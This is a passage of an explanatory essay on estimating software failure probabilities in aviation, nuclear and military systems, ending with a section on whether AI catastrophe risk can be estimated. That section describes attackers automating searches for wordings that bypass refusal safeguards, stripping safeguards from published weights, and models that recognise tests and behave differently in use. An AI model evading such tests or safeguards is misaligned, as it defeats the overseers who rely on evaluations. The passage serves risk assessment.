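Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment that both 1993 papers cite. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one team gets a case wrong, the other teams are more likely to have got it wrong too. According to Littlewood and Strigini, several versions are still better than one, but the improvement is much smaller than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. To measure how often the versions fail together, testers would have to observe the whole system for long enough,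 which is the same problem they face with a single version.

### What number goes into the risk calculation

Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept more modest reliability requirements or give up on proving reliability by experiment, and they like neither option. A risk calculation for a whole aircraft or power plant must still either include software or deliberately leave it out, and industries have made different choices.

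Civil aviation does not assign software a failure probability. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical. It therefore advises manufacturers to match the rigor of development to the severity of a malfunction, and refers them to DO-178, an industry document, for software. The 2011 edition, DO-178C, has five software levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure to E for software with no effect on safety. The level determines how much work the developers must do and is not meant to be converted into a failure rate.

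Software is not given a failure probability because, as the 1993 papers explain, there is no trusted way to estimate one. Littlewood and Strigini quote the DO-178 guidance of the time, whose drafters had looked for ways to estimate the probability of errors remaining after verification and found none that deserved enough confidence. DO-178C still discusses software reliability models as an alternative method, along with exhaustive input testing and service history, according to the section headings in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014).

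The levels would be hard to convert into failure rates anyway. Rushby counts 28 objectives at level D, 57 at level C, 65 at level B and 66 at level A in DO-178B, the previous edition. From level B to level A, the tolerated probability of the corresponding aircraft failure falls by a factor of 100, while the number of objectives rises by one. The higher levels also require more independent checking, so the count understates the difference. But no theory explains why one more objective and more independent checking should make software 100 times more reliable.

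Leaving software out of the sum gives the same result as assuming that it never fails. Jones (2024) objected on a mailing list for system safety engineers that if the failure rate is zero by definition, software can never count as the cause of a failure. This is a fair criticism of the calculation, though a crash investigator can still blame the software. Aviation also has a safeguard that does not depend on the calculation. Designers must assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic.

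The FAA makes similar choices outside software. It considers the probability of crew or maintenance errors infeasible to quantify. If a warning is easy to recognize and the response does not overload the crew, analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly. For some evacuation equipment, too many emergencies are possible for anyone to calculate a probability, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

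IEC 61508, the standard for industrial control systems, does give each of its four safety integrity levels a band of tolerable failure rates. For a function in continuous use, the band for level 1 runs from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours to one in a million, and for level 4 from one in 100 million to one in a billion. Supporting even the loosest level 4 claim by testing would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. Software developers therefore meet a level by following the practices that the standard recommends for it. An engineer who then copies the level's failure rate into a risk calculation is treating a target as a measurement. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that it was "astonishing" that users of the standard still did not agree on what following the practices shows about the reliability of the finished system.

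Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1991 draft guide from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the British nuclear regulator, which did not allow the assumed probability of failure on demand for safety-critical software to be lower than 1 in 10,000. A plant that needs more protection has to get it from something other than that software. For example, the protection system of the Sizewell B power station needed a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. If the software is assumed to have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a separate system that fails independently would have to reduce the overall probability by a further factor of 1,000.

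A cap of this kind is crude, since it treats a tiny program and a huge one alike. But it keeps anyone from reaching a very small number by assuming that the software is excellent, and it encourages designers to build backups that don't rely on software. The cap becomes harder to work within as requirements rise. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of a later reactor, the proposed UK EPR, needed a failure probability of 1 in a billion. Under the cap, the other system would have to provide the remaining factor of 100,000.

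US military engineers go to the opposite extreme from aviation and often assume that the software always fails. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) cites a 2010 military handbook that tells engineers to use a failure probability of 1 unless analysis or an assurance rationale supports a lower number. Smith uses this rule to check whether engineers have chosen the right software control category. For example, if setting the software's failure probability to 1 also makes the mishap certain, the software is probably autonomous.

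Smith applied the method to a fictitious launcher, with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for hardware and 1 in 1,000 for operators. When he set the software's failure probability to 1, the probability of an accidental launch was about one in a million. When he lowered it to 0.1, the result fell to about 4 in a trillion, roughly 270,000 times lower. The result can fall that far only if the tree multiplies several software failure probabilities together as though the failures were independent, an assumption that failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A slightly optimistic guess about software can therefore make the estimate for the whole system far too low, and setting the software's failure probability to 1 prevents this.

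### Software that might be perfect

Developers who follow DO-178C or the military tasks spend most of their effort looking for mistakes and removing them. This raises the chance that no dangerous mistake is left, but it does not show how often any that remain will cause a failure. Littlewood and Rushby developed a way to connect that chance to the frequency of failure, based on an idea that Rushby credits to Littlewood and Strigini.

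They call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. A misspelled menu doesn't make a program imperfect in this sense. A program that follows its specification exactly is imperfect if the specification is dangerous. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the chance that it is. Perfect software never fails, so the chance of failure is at most

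chance that the software is imperfect × chance that it fails if it is imperfect.

Verification lowers the first number, and testing puts a limit on the second. Rushby applies this to a nuclear protection system. An assessor who gives no credit for verification in effect sets the chance of imperfection at 1, so testing alone has to show a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean demands. If careful verification justifies a 10 percent chance of imperfection, testing only has to show 1 in 1,000:

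0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.

This takes about 3,000 clean demands, a tenth as many.

The 10 percent needs support as well. It can be thought of as the share of imperfect programs among all those that similar teams might have written for the same job with the same checks. A formula from Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows roughly how much experience this would take. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight perfect programs in a row would justify a 10 percent chance of imperfection, but a chance of 1 in 10,000 would take 9,998. In practice, the earlier programs were written for different problems, and nobody knows that they were perfect. It therefore seems defensible to give good development modest credit, but not very large credit.

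The two numbers can also go wrong together. Imagine an assessor who doesn't know whether a development team was careful or careless and considers both equally likely:

| | Chance of imperfection | Chance of failure if imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Careless team | 0.19 | 0.0019 | 0.000361 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.000181 |

The averages in the first two columns multiply to 0.0001, but the average of the products is almost twice as high. Rushby accounts for this by describing the assessor's beliefs about the two numbers jointly, which is more accurate but harder.

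The approach is most useful for a system with two separate channels, either of which can prevent an accident. The experiments with several versions showed that engineers cannot just multiply the failure probabilities of two programs, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. But whether a program is perfect doesn't depend on which case comes up. If a complex channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and a simple one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, then by Rushby's argument we can multiply the two to get 1 in 10 million, the figure needed for Sizewell B. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter about the method, any engineer can do this arithmetic even though the true failure probability will probably never be known. The assessor's estimates still have to be sound, and a mistaken requirement that both channels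 share could make both fail.

The theory gives the best justification for requiring more rigorous work when the stakes are higher, since such work makes it more likely that no dangerous mistake remains, but it gives no figure for the increase. Rushby offers two interpretations of aircraft software's record. Either DO-178B reduces the chance of imperfection below 1 in a billion, or it reduces it only to about 1 in 10,000 and the manufacturers' extensive testing contributes another factor of 1,000. He says he does not know which is true.

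### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation may rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed how much this matters for very small probabilities in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about unlikely disasters such as an accident at a particle accelerator. They split the probability of a disaster into two parts:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

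Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a fatal software failure during a mission at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious error, and if it does, the chance of a fatal failure is 1 in 10,000. The total is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000001, or one in 10 million.

This is about 100 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of an error. Having a second team check the reasoning could therefore change the total a lot more than making the calculation more precise, which would hardly affect it.

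Butler and Finelli give an example of how such an error could go undetected in testing. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A one-year test would most likely show no shared failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would claim a rate of 3 failures in 100 million hours, when the real rate is more than 300 times higher.

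Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) raise a similar concern in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They argue that an expert can rarely be certain of a reliability claim, so a safety argument should treat the expert's doubt formally. For example, an expert might be 99 percent confident that a program fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000. If we know nothing about the remaining 1 percent, we have to allow that the program might then fail on every demand. We can therefore safely conclude only that its chance of failing on a given demand is at most about 1 in 100.

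This problem affects larger estimates much less. If the report had put the chance of failure at 1 in 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error could add at most a tenth to the figure. So the formula gives much more reason to distrust extremely small numbers than to avoid numbers altogether. The formula also applies to required analysis and testing, because the argument that completing a list of tasks makes a system safe enough can be flawed too.

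### The case for estimating anyway

Engineers who estimate software reliability mostly accept these limits, but they complain that other engineers use the limits as an excuse to stop estimating even where estimates are possible.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, starts from the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. To decide whether another safety measure is worth its cost, somebody has to know roughly how much risk it would remove. Ashmore claims that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He concedes that quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case, so standards are unlikely to demand it. But where quantification is possible, a project that only follows the standard may miss chances to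 reduce risk.

An estimate of the software's failure probability can help the army decide whether to buy a second backup for the truck from the previous section. An engineer who always assumes that the software will fail gets a crash probability of 1 in 1,000 per emergency, however good the software is, because the calculation then depends only on the backup brake. Suppose realistic tests have shown that the software fails in no more than 1 of 10,000 emergencies. If the brake and the software fail independently, the probability of a crash is at most 1 in 10 million, and the army might do better to spend the money for a second backup on driver training. If the tests had shown a failure in 1 of 10 emergencies, the army would have a much stronger reason to buy the second backup.

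Littlewood and Strigini also consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when the rest of the system has them. An estimate of an aircraft's total risk that omits software is too low by an unknown amount. At least, they want analysts to try different failure probabilities for the software, including the worst case, and see how the total changes. This takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to believe a particular value.

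In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini describe two groups who oppose demanding probabilities for design mistakes. Some are practitioners they respect, who think the demand wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves, and who would rather have better assurance practices without numbers. Others cite Littlewood and Strigini's own work to defend aviation's approach, arguing that nobody should have to prove what cannot be proven. Littlewood and Strigini reply that deciding which practices are better requires asking which ones make accidents rarer, and that is a question about probability. They also think that if nobody can be confident in a system before it enters service, the people who decide about it should be told.

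The worry about self-deception is still serious. Decision-makers can mistake a guess for a measurement, and the launcher example shows how much a small change in the guess can affect the result. An estimate is much safer if it comes with the number of tests behind it, the test conditions and the confidence they justify. Readers can then see whether it is based on 30,000 realistic trials or on someone's trust in the developers.

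Littlewood and Strigini deny proposing a universal limit such as 1 in 10,000, although other writers often attribute one to them. The lowest failure probability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. A reactor protection program can in principle consist of a few lines of code without an operating system, while air traffic control depends on huge networks of interacting software. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that if the evidence cannot show that a system meets a requirement, the authorities could accept a less strict one, at least early in the system's life, and openly defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk.

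## Does more rigorous assurance make software safer?

Extra analysis finds dangerous mistakes in software, but nobody has shown that a higher level of rigor finds more of them than the level below. Hardly anyone has compared the levels, and the best-known comparison has a serious flaw. Checks against requirements also miss mistakes in the requirements, and those mistakes seem to cause most accidents involving software.

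McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, asked whether risk varies with the level of rigor, as the standards assume. That same year, two British analysts reported a result suggesting that risk might not vary with rigor at the top of the scale.

### The C-130J study

In the 1990s, the UK Ministry of Defence bought the C-130J, a new version of Lockheed's Hercules transport aircraft. Because the aircraft contained many safety-critical programs, the Ministry commissioned a detailed third-party assessment (Granville and Harrison, 1998). The analysts used static analysis, which examines code without running it. Its methods range from reading the code to proving mathematically that it matches its specification.

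*Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) presents lessons from the Ministry's use of static analysis on military aircraft. German published a version of the paper in the defense software journal *CrossTalk* in 2003. He reported no significant difference in anomaly rates between software at levels A and B of DO-178B, the two highest levels in civil aviation. The analysts counted anything they thought was wrong as an anomaly, and only about 1 percent of the anomalies had safety implications.

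German did find large differences between programming languages:

| Language | Average lines of code per anomaly | Anomalies per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6 to 38 | 26 to 167 |
| Pascal | 20 | 50 |
| Ada | 40 | 25 |
| Lucol | 80 | 12.5 |
| SPARK | 250 | 4 |

SPARK is a restricted form of Ada that makes it easier to prove things about a program.

*Software Hazard and Safety Analysis* (McDermid, 2002) reports that analysts examined about 550,000 lines of C-130J code and at first found around 50 anomalies that might be critical to safety, or one in every 11,000 lines. Lockheed's later builds no longer contained them. This is good evidence that rigorous analysis finds dangerous mistakes. Reading the code to become familiar with it was by far the most effective method, followed by full mathematical proof, while cheaper automated checks found relatively little.

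The work was also fairly cheap. According to German, independent analysis of finished software cost less than $13 million per aircraft type on average, under 0.4 percent of the development cost. If analyzing the C-130J's software cost that much, the Ministry paid at most about $260,000 for each potentially dangerous anomaly found.

The comparison between levels A and B is much weaker evidence. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a pair of exchanges on a mailing list for safety engineers, Daniels (2019) objected that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification. He had led one of the teams that analyzed it. Because of time pressure, the teams worked while Lockheed and its suppliers were still developing the software. They also counted everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents.

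Level A mainly adds modified condition/decision coverage to level B. This is the strict test requirement that exposed the truck's faulty braking condition in an earlier section. If Daniels is right, the study examined software on which these tests had not yet been run. The tests could not have removed any mistakes by then, so the study could hardly have found a difference between the two levels.

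Sources disagree about when the analysis took place. Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK A successful contribution to the Lockheed C130-J Hercules II* reports that it came after certification and found significant safety-critical errors in level A code. Praxis sold SPARK and had a commercial reason to stress what ordinary certification misses. Its account covers the work of Aerosystems, which analyzed about half of the software, and Daniels allows that some programs may have completed the certification process. Granville and Harrison described the assessment before the Ministry received its aircraft, which fits Daniels's account somewhat better but does not show how far each program had got.

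Daniels also has an interest in the question, because he works in software verification. He quoted German's finding in a 2014 paper without raising this objection. But even if Praxis's account is right, the result would cover only two neighboring levels. German published anomaly rates by language, not by level, so readers can't tell how large a difference the analysts might have missed.

The language comparison has problems too. The figure of 4 anomalies per 1,000 lines comes from a single SPARK program, whose developers had also written its requirements in a mathematical form. Their method, skill and choice of language could all have contributed to the low rate. At the other extreme, one C program had 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines. Daniels analyzed it and found that the design didn't match the requirements and the code didn't match the design. A certification engineer rejected the program,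 and Lockheed bought a replacement from another supplier.

### An argument built on the study

The study influenced people who wanted to abolish levels. In the conference talk *Issues in Safety Assurance*, Thomas (2003) argued that safety integrity levels (the grades used in IEC 61508) harm safety. He pointed out that reserving the strongest methods for the highest levels makes sense only if those methods reduce failures and cost too much to use everywhere. He used German and Mooney's result to dispute that the methods reduce failures. When Daniels explained his objections in 2019, Thomas replied that the article seemed grossly misleading if the data was that poor, and that "it certainly misled me".

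Thomas's case against the second assumption is independent of the comparison of levels. He says several projects have achieved much lower defect rates and also saved money, because avoiding a mistake is cheaper than finding it late. Praxis reports that Lockheed converted a piece of C-130J code to SPARK and within minutes found an error that a week of testing had failed to find. Lockheed also reported passing the aviation authority's tests for less than a fifth of the usual cost. These are success stories from a vendor and its customer, so they probably overstate the typical saving. But if careful methods pay for themselves even some of the time, a standard should require them for less critical software too.

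That argument supports raising the lower levels, but it doesn't show that the extra work at the highest level is wasted. Some work, such as independent review of every safety function, will still be too expensive for a program that can cause at worst a minor injury. Developers need a way to decide which software should get that work, and the severity of a failure is a sensible guide even if nobody has measured how much each extra task helps.

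### What aviation's safety record can show

Defenders of rigorous assurance can cite aviation's strong safety record. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and found no accident in passenger service in which a software failure had destroyed an aircraft. He called this "a comforting and surprising result". A Federal Aviation Administration-sponsored study credits DO-178B and a related standard with helping to produce systems with excellent operational histories.

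Rushby lists one aircraft accident that investigators would probably attribute to software. In 2008, an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, suddenly pitched down after software let faulty sensor readings through, but the crew landed the aircraft. He also lists several incidents, including a fuel emergency on an A340 in 2005.

The count depends on what we call a software failure. In 1993, a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw after its software delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers. The landing had not met the conditions for deploying them that were set in the software's requirements. Two people died and the aircraft was destroyed. Daniels does not count the crash as a software failure because the program did what its requirements specified. This is a fair way to judge the programmers, but it leaves out errors in the requirements, which can also be fatal.

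Even a perfect record would not reveal how much of the credit belongs to rigorous assurance, because strong backups can make up for poor software. Imagine two fleets:

| | Software failures per flight hour | Share of failures that cause an accident | Accidents per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, weak backups | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| Poor software, strong backups | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |

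The software in the second fleet fails 100 times as often, but both fleets have the same accident rate.

Real airliners have strong backups, including their pilots. In 2005, a unit that supplies air and motion data failed on a Boeing 777 northwest of Perth, causing an upset. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that aviation has relied on automation less than people suppose, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when it fails.

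Redundant equipment also differs between aircraft. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp) surveyed standards and past civil air programs and found no preferred way to protect against a software fault that disables several channels at once. Two aircraft with software at the same assurance level may therefore have quite different protection if that software fails.

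Conservative design and organizational culture make the comparison harder still. Rushby, quoted by Daniels, attributes DO-178B's apparent success to sound prescriptions and diligent execution, but perhaps also to safety culture, experience and conservatism. Aircraft designs change slowly, so much of the software does a job that engineers already understand. Manufacturers also give their most critical software both the most assurance and the most backups. To separate the effect of assurance from that of backups, researchers would need to compare similar aircraft whose software received different amounts of assurance, which no regulator would allow with passengers on board.

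Reports of failures that did not cause accidents would help, because they would show how often the software fails before pilots and backups intervene. Daniels thinks companies are unlikely to release such data, if they have collected it at all.

### The case against the standards

*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, finds little compelling evidence that software safety standards work overall. They describe relying on untested standards as an experiment in which developers build software and find out later whether it is safe. They reject aviation's history as evidence because nobody has measured the correlation between following a standard and avoiding accidents, and because careful developers might both follow the standard and build safe software for other reasons. A standard that suited older aircraft might also work less well for more complex or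 more autonomous systems.

The evidence for individual techniques is often thin as well. In the 1990s, Fenton and Neil complained in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* that many standards recommended or required technologies that nobody had shown to be effective.

Another reason for doubt is that the standards disagree with each other. McDermid and Pumfrey asked in 2001 why there was no consensus on software safety. In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) attributes this to committees negotiating standards that don't match what any company actually does and that users interpret in different ways. If engineers had strong evidence about which techniques prevent accidents, we would expect the committees to agree more. Still, disagreement doesn't show that every standard is ineffective. McDermid noted in 2002 that the standards share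 many underlying ideas and differ mainly in how they treat systematic failures.

Daniels largely accepts the criticism but uses it to answer companies that want to cut costs and argue that some DO-178B objectives are unnecessary. If nobody knows why the process works, he says, dropping an objective might remove the one thing that prevents an accident. This is a good reason to be careful about weakening a standard with a long record of success, but not to copy the whole standard into a new industry, where whatever makes it work may be missing.

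Standards could also work even if some of the tasks they require are not useful. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a standard might keep incompetent developers out of the market, or give certifiers the power to insist on a better design. The rejected C-130J program fits this explanation, since its supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and the certification process stopped the program. But some participants in Graydon and Holloway's workshop thought the best teams would build equally safe software without the standards. Both views could be right if standards make a large difference to weak suppliers but almost none to strong ones.

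Researchers can more easily test whether higher assurance levels uncover more defects than whether they reduce accidents. Daniels proposes having one team verify existing open-source software to level D, while another verifies the same software to level C and then does the extra work for levels B and A. Researchers would record the defects found and the effort spent. The second team would know the code better by the time it reached level A, so it might find more defects for that reason alone. Using a separate team for each level would cost more but give a clearer answer.

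McDermid suggests a cheaper first step, in which experts map out what each level of a standard leaves uncertain and check whether the higher levels leave less. He suspects that some standards would fail this check, and names the European railway software standard EN 50128 as an example. If a standard failed, nobody would need to pay for a larger experiment to know that its levels need revising.

### Mistakes in the requirements

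Nancy Leveson, one of the researchers behind the experiment with 27 program versions, has long argued that most accidents involving software come from wrong or incomplete requirements. The software does what somebody asked for, but the request was unsafe. Similarly, Ladkin (2005) tells programmers that faulty requirements may not be their fault, but code written to meet them still won't do what is needed.

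The aviation evidence supports her. Rushby says that investigators always trace the problems in aircraft software to flawed requirements, made worse by unexpected interactions after the first failure. Daniels finds the same pattern in most of the incidents in Ladkin's compendium. McDermid's 2002 paper cites an estimate that typical hazard analyses identify only 80 percent of hazards. If so, one hazard in five never becomes a safety requirement, and checking the code against the requirements will not reveal it.

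Defenders of rigorous assurance can use the same evidence to support it. Daniels knows of very few incidents that happened because software did not meet its requirements. If almost all the failures come from flawed requirements, the checks on the code are probably working. We should expect flawed requirements to cause a large share of the remaining accidents once developers have become good at everything else.

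DO-178B also deliberately leaves the safety of the requirements to other parts of the certification process. It assumes that a safety analysis of the whole aircraft has already produced suitable requirements, and it is used to check whether the software meets them. Rushby thinks the handover from the safety analysis to software development is the main weakness, and he suggests extending the analysis down to the high-level software requirements. He thinks the coverage tests do give some indirect help, because developers can't write tests that thorough from vague requirements.

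Leveson's criticism applies less to MIL-STD-882E, which requires contractors to analyze the software's requirements at the three most critical levels of its software criticality index (SwCI). But an analyst can only question a requirement if she can imagine a situation in which it is unsafe. The extra work required at SwCI 1 is code analysis, which is the part least likely to help her imagine one.

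### Why Britain moved from levels to arguments

The Ministry of Defence also had doubts about prescribing fixed levels and methods. The 1996 edition of Defence Standard 00-56, the ministry's main safety management standard, assigned integrity levels, and a companion standard prescribed demanding methods for safety-critical software. The 2004 edition of 00-56 replaced the prescribed levels with a requirement for a safety case.

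The Ministry had used safety arguments for aircraft since 1992. German gives two reasons in CrossTalk: an argument does not restrict the design by being too prescriptive, and it can cope with rapidly changing technology. Standards that prescribe a process mostly assume that a contractor writes new software by conventional means. *Software Safety Arguments*, a paper motivated by work in aerospace, notes that they give little guidance on commercial off-the-shelf components or programs that generate code automatically. Under such a standard, the developer and the assessor simply accept that following the process for a given level achieves the safety required at that level.

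When a standard prescribes a fixed list of tasks, a contractor who tests a program to the highest level of coverage has completed one of them. In a safety case, the contractor must also explain which hazard the tests address, why the test conditions resemble actual use, and what other evidence covers the dangers that tests can't reveal. The contractor can instead use different evidence if it supports the same claim.

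This freedom makes the assessor's job harder. Project teams soon missed the guidance that the old approach had provided, and the team responsible for the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter had trouble determining whether its engine control and cockpit display software was safe. The Ministry commissioned a guide to best practice, published in 2009, which included advice on using civil standards such as DO-178B as evidence in military projects. This partly restored the role of prescribed tasks, now as evidence in the safety argument.

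A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. The fire did not involve software, but the same assumption could undermine a safety case for software. Rushby mentions the Nimrod when he suggests that aviation's prescriptive approach may work better than a safety case.

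The British change therefore addressed a real objection, but it did not prove that arguments prevent more accidents than levels do. McDermid, who favored evidence about the product over prescribed processes, conceded in 2001 that neither approach could readily show that software risk was as low as reasonably practicable. A sensible compromise is to require a minimum set of tasks and ask developers to explain why those tasks are enough for their system.

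### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when engineers underestimate the severity of a failure. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when that angle became too high. MCAS read the angle from one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum stabilizer movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

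Boeing's engineers rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". In civil aviation, "major" is two grades below "catastrophic", and the tolerated probability is about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, compared with 1 in a billion for catastrophic failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that the rating assumed pilots would recognize the problem and immediately correct it by pulling back on the controls, adjusting the trim and, if necessary, following a memorized procedure to switch off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer.

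Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but only by moving the stabilizer. In a real cockpit, a false sensor reading also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude. According to the Safety Board, Boeing's tests did not include these effects, so the pilots in the simulator had a much easier problem to diagnose.

The rating then reduced later work. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee explained in its final report on the Lion Air crash that a major rating did not require Boeing to examine the failure with a fault tree or a detailed analysis of failure modes and their effects, which were mandatory only for the two higher grades. These methods are used to examine questions such as what happens if a sensor gives a false reading, which was the question that mattered in this case. The committee concluded that incorrect assumptions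 about pilots and an incomplete review of the cockpit effects had made reliance on a single sensor seem acceptable.

On the Lion Air flight, a badly calibrated sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the stabilizer motor, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. Boeing's assumption was therefore true of some crews in some circumstances, but the design was safe only if it was true of nearly all crews and circumstances.

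Boeing had evidence that the assumption was weak. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to an unintended activation within four seconds, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

More careful checking of the code would probably not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS did what its requirements specified. A higher rating might have prevented them, because engineers would have had to examine the sensor and the cockpit as well as the program. The redesign that regulators approved in 2020 compares two sensors and allows only one activation for each high-angle event.

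MIL-STD-882E would have made this mistake harder. Boeing gave a lower severity rating because it trusted pilots to intervene. Under the military standard, engineers rate severity by the worst credible mishap and consider the pilots separately, when they rate the software's control. An unintended dive can kill everyone on board, so the severity would be Catastrophic. Trusting the pilots could at most move MCAS from category 1 to category 2, and both require SwCI 1. An engineer could still argue for category 3 by calling the pilots a redundant safeguard, so the standard depends on someone challenging such claims, including those that AI developers make about their own models.

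## Can the likelihood of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

Whether the likelihood can be estimated depends on the catastrophe. A developer can run a test thousands of times to measure how often a model's safeguards fail. To estimate the chance that somebody will use a model to cause mass casualties, researchers have to combine data on past attacks with expert judgment about how much the model would help an attacker. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them, has never happened on a catastrophic scale, and experts disagree about how it would happen.

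A company can measure how many dangerous requests its safeguards block in a test, but that doesn't tell it the chance of a catastrophe. If the safeguards block 99.9 percent of these requests, the chance of a catastrophe could be far lower than 0.1 percent, because most people who get a dangerous answer can't or won't use it. It could also be higher, because one determined attacker can try thousands of times.

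### What 10,000 clean trials show

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with making a dangerous virus, then tests it with 10,000 different requests. The model refuses every one. By the rule for failure-free tests from an earlier section, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300 requests.

This result is useful, and the developer can get it in an afternoon because models are cheap to run. It is less reassuring for a model with many users, because the bound still allows 300 dangerous answers a year if people send the model a million such requests in that time.

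The bound also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, and an attacker will try to make sure that they don't. Imagine that one wording in a million gets past the safeguard. If the developer tests 10,000 wordings at random, the chance of missing it is

e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99, or 99 percent.

An attacker who automates a million random attempts has a chance of finding it of

1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

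Once an attacker finds a wording that gets past the safeguard, the safeguard fails every time for him and anyone he shares the wording with, even though the developer's bound on the failure rate was correct for the average request. Valves don't have this problem, since no adversary is searching for the pressure at which a corroded valve will stick.

A change of setting can invalidate the bound even without an attacker. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its prompts, the tools connected to it and the systems around it. Ten thousand refusals in a chat window are therefore weak evidence that the same model will refuse when it can browse the web and run programs. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), users can modify the model to remove the safeguard.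 Some models can also recognize when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

Developers can get a better idea of the danger by paying skilled people to attack a safeguard and recording how long they take to break it. But the result depends on who the attackers are and which methods they know, and attackers will know more methods next year.

### Breaking misuse into steps

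Even a perfect measurement of the safeguard would leave out most of what determines the harm from misuse, such as how many people want to attack and what else they need. Analysts in other industries use probabilistic risk assessment for problems like this. They list the chains of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each event and combine these probabilities. The method gained prominence during the Apollo program, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely various sequences of failures are to damage a reactor core.

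Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the method needs changes for AI. An analyst can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no comparable parts. They therefore model the path from a model's abilities to harm in society. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarize their formula for likelihood, which in plain words is

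chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone then misuses it × chance that the misuse causes harm.

Assessors choose probability bands that span orders of magnitude, so they don't have to give exact probabilities. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The severity scale runs up to global catastrophe, so it separates disasters that MIL-STD-882E puts in a single category.

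Broad bands make the judgments easier but don't prevent large errors. If an assessor chooses 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for the three factors, their product is 1 in 10,000. If each choice was one band too low, the correct product is 1 in 10.

### A worked example: ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. Several of the researchers, including Murray and Quarks, work at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management. The paper's most detailed example is a ransomware attack in which a criminal group breaks into a small company, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands money.

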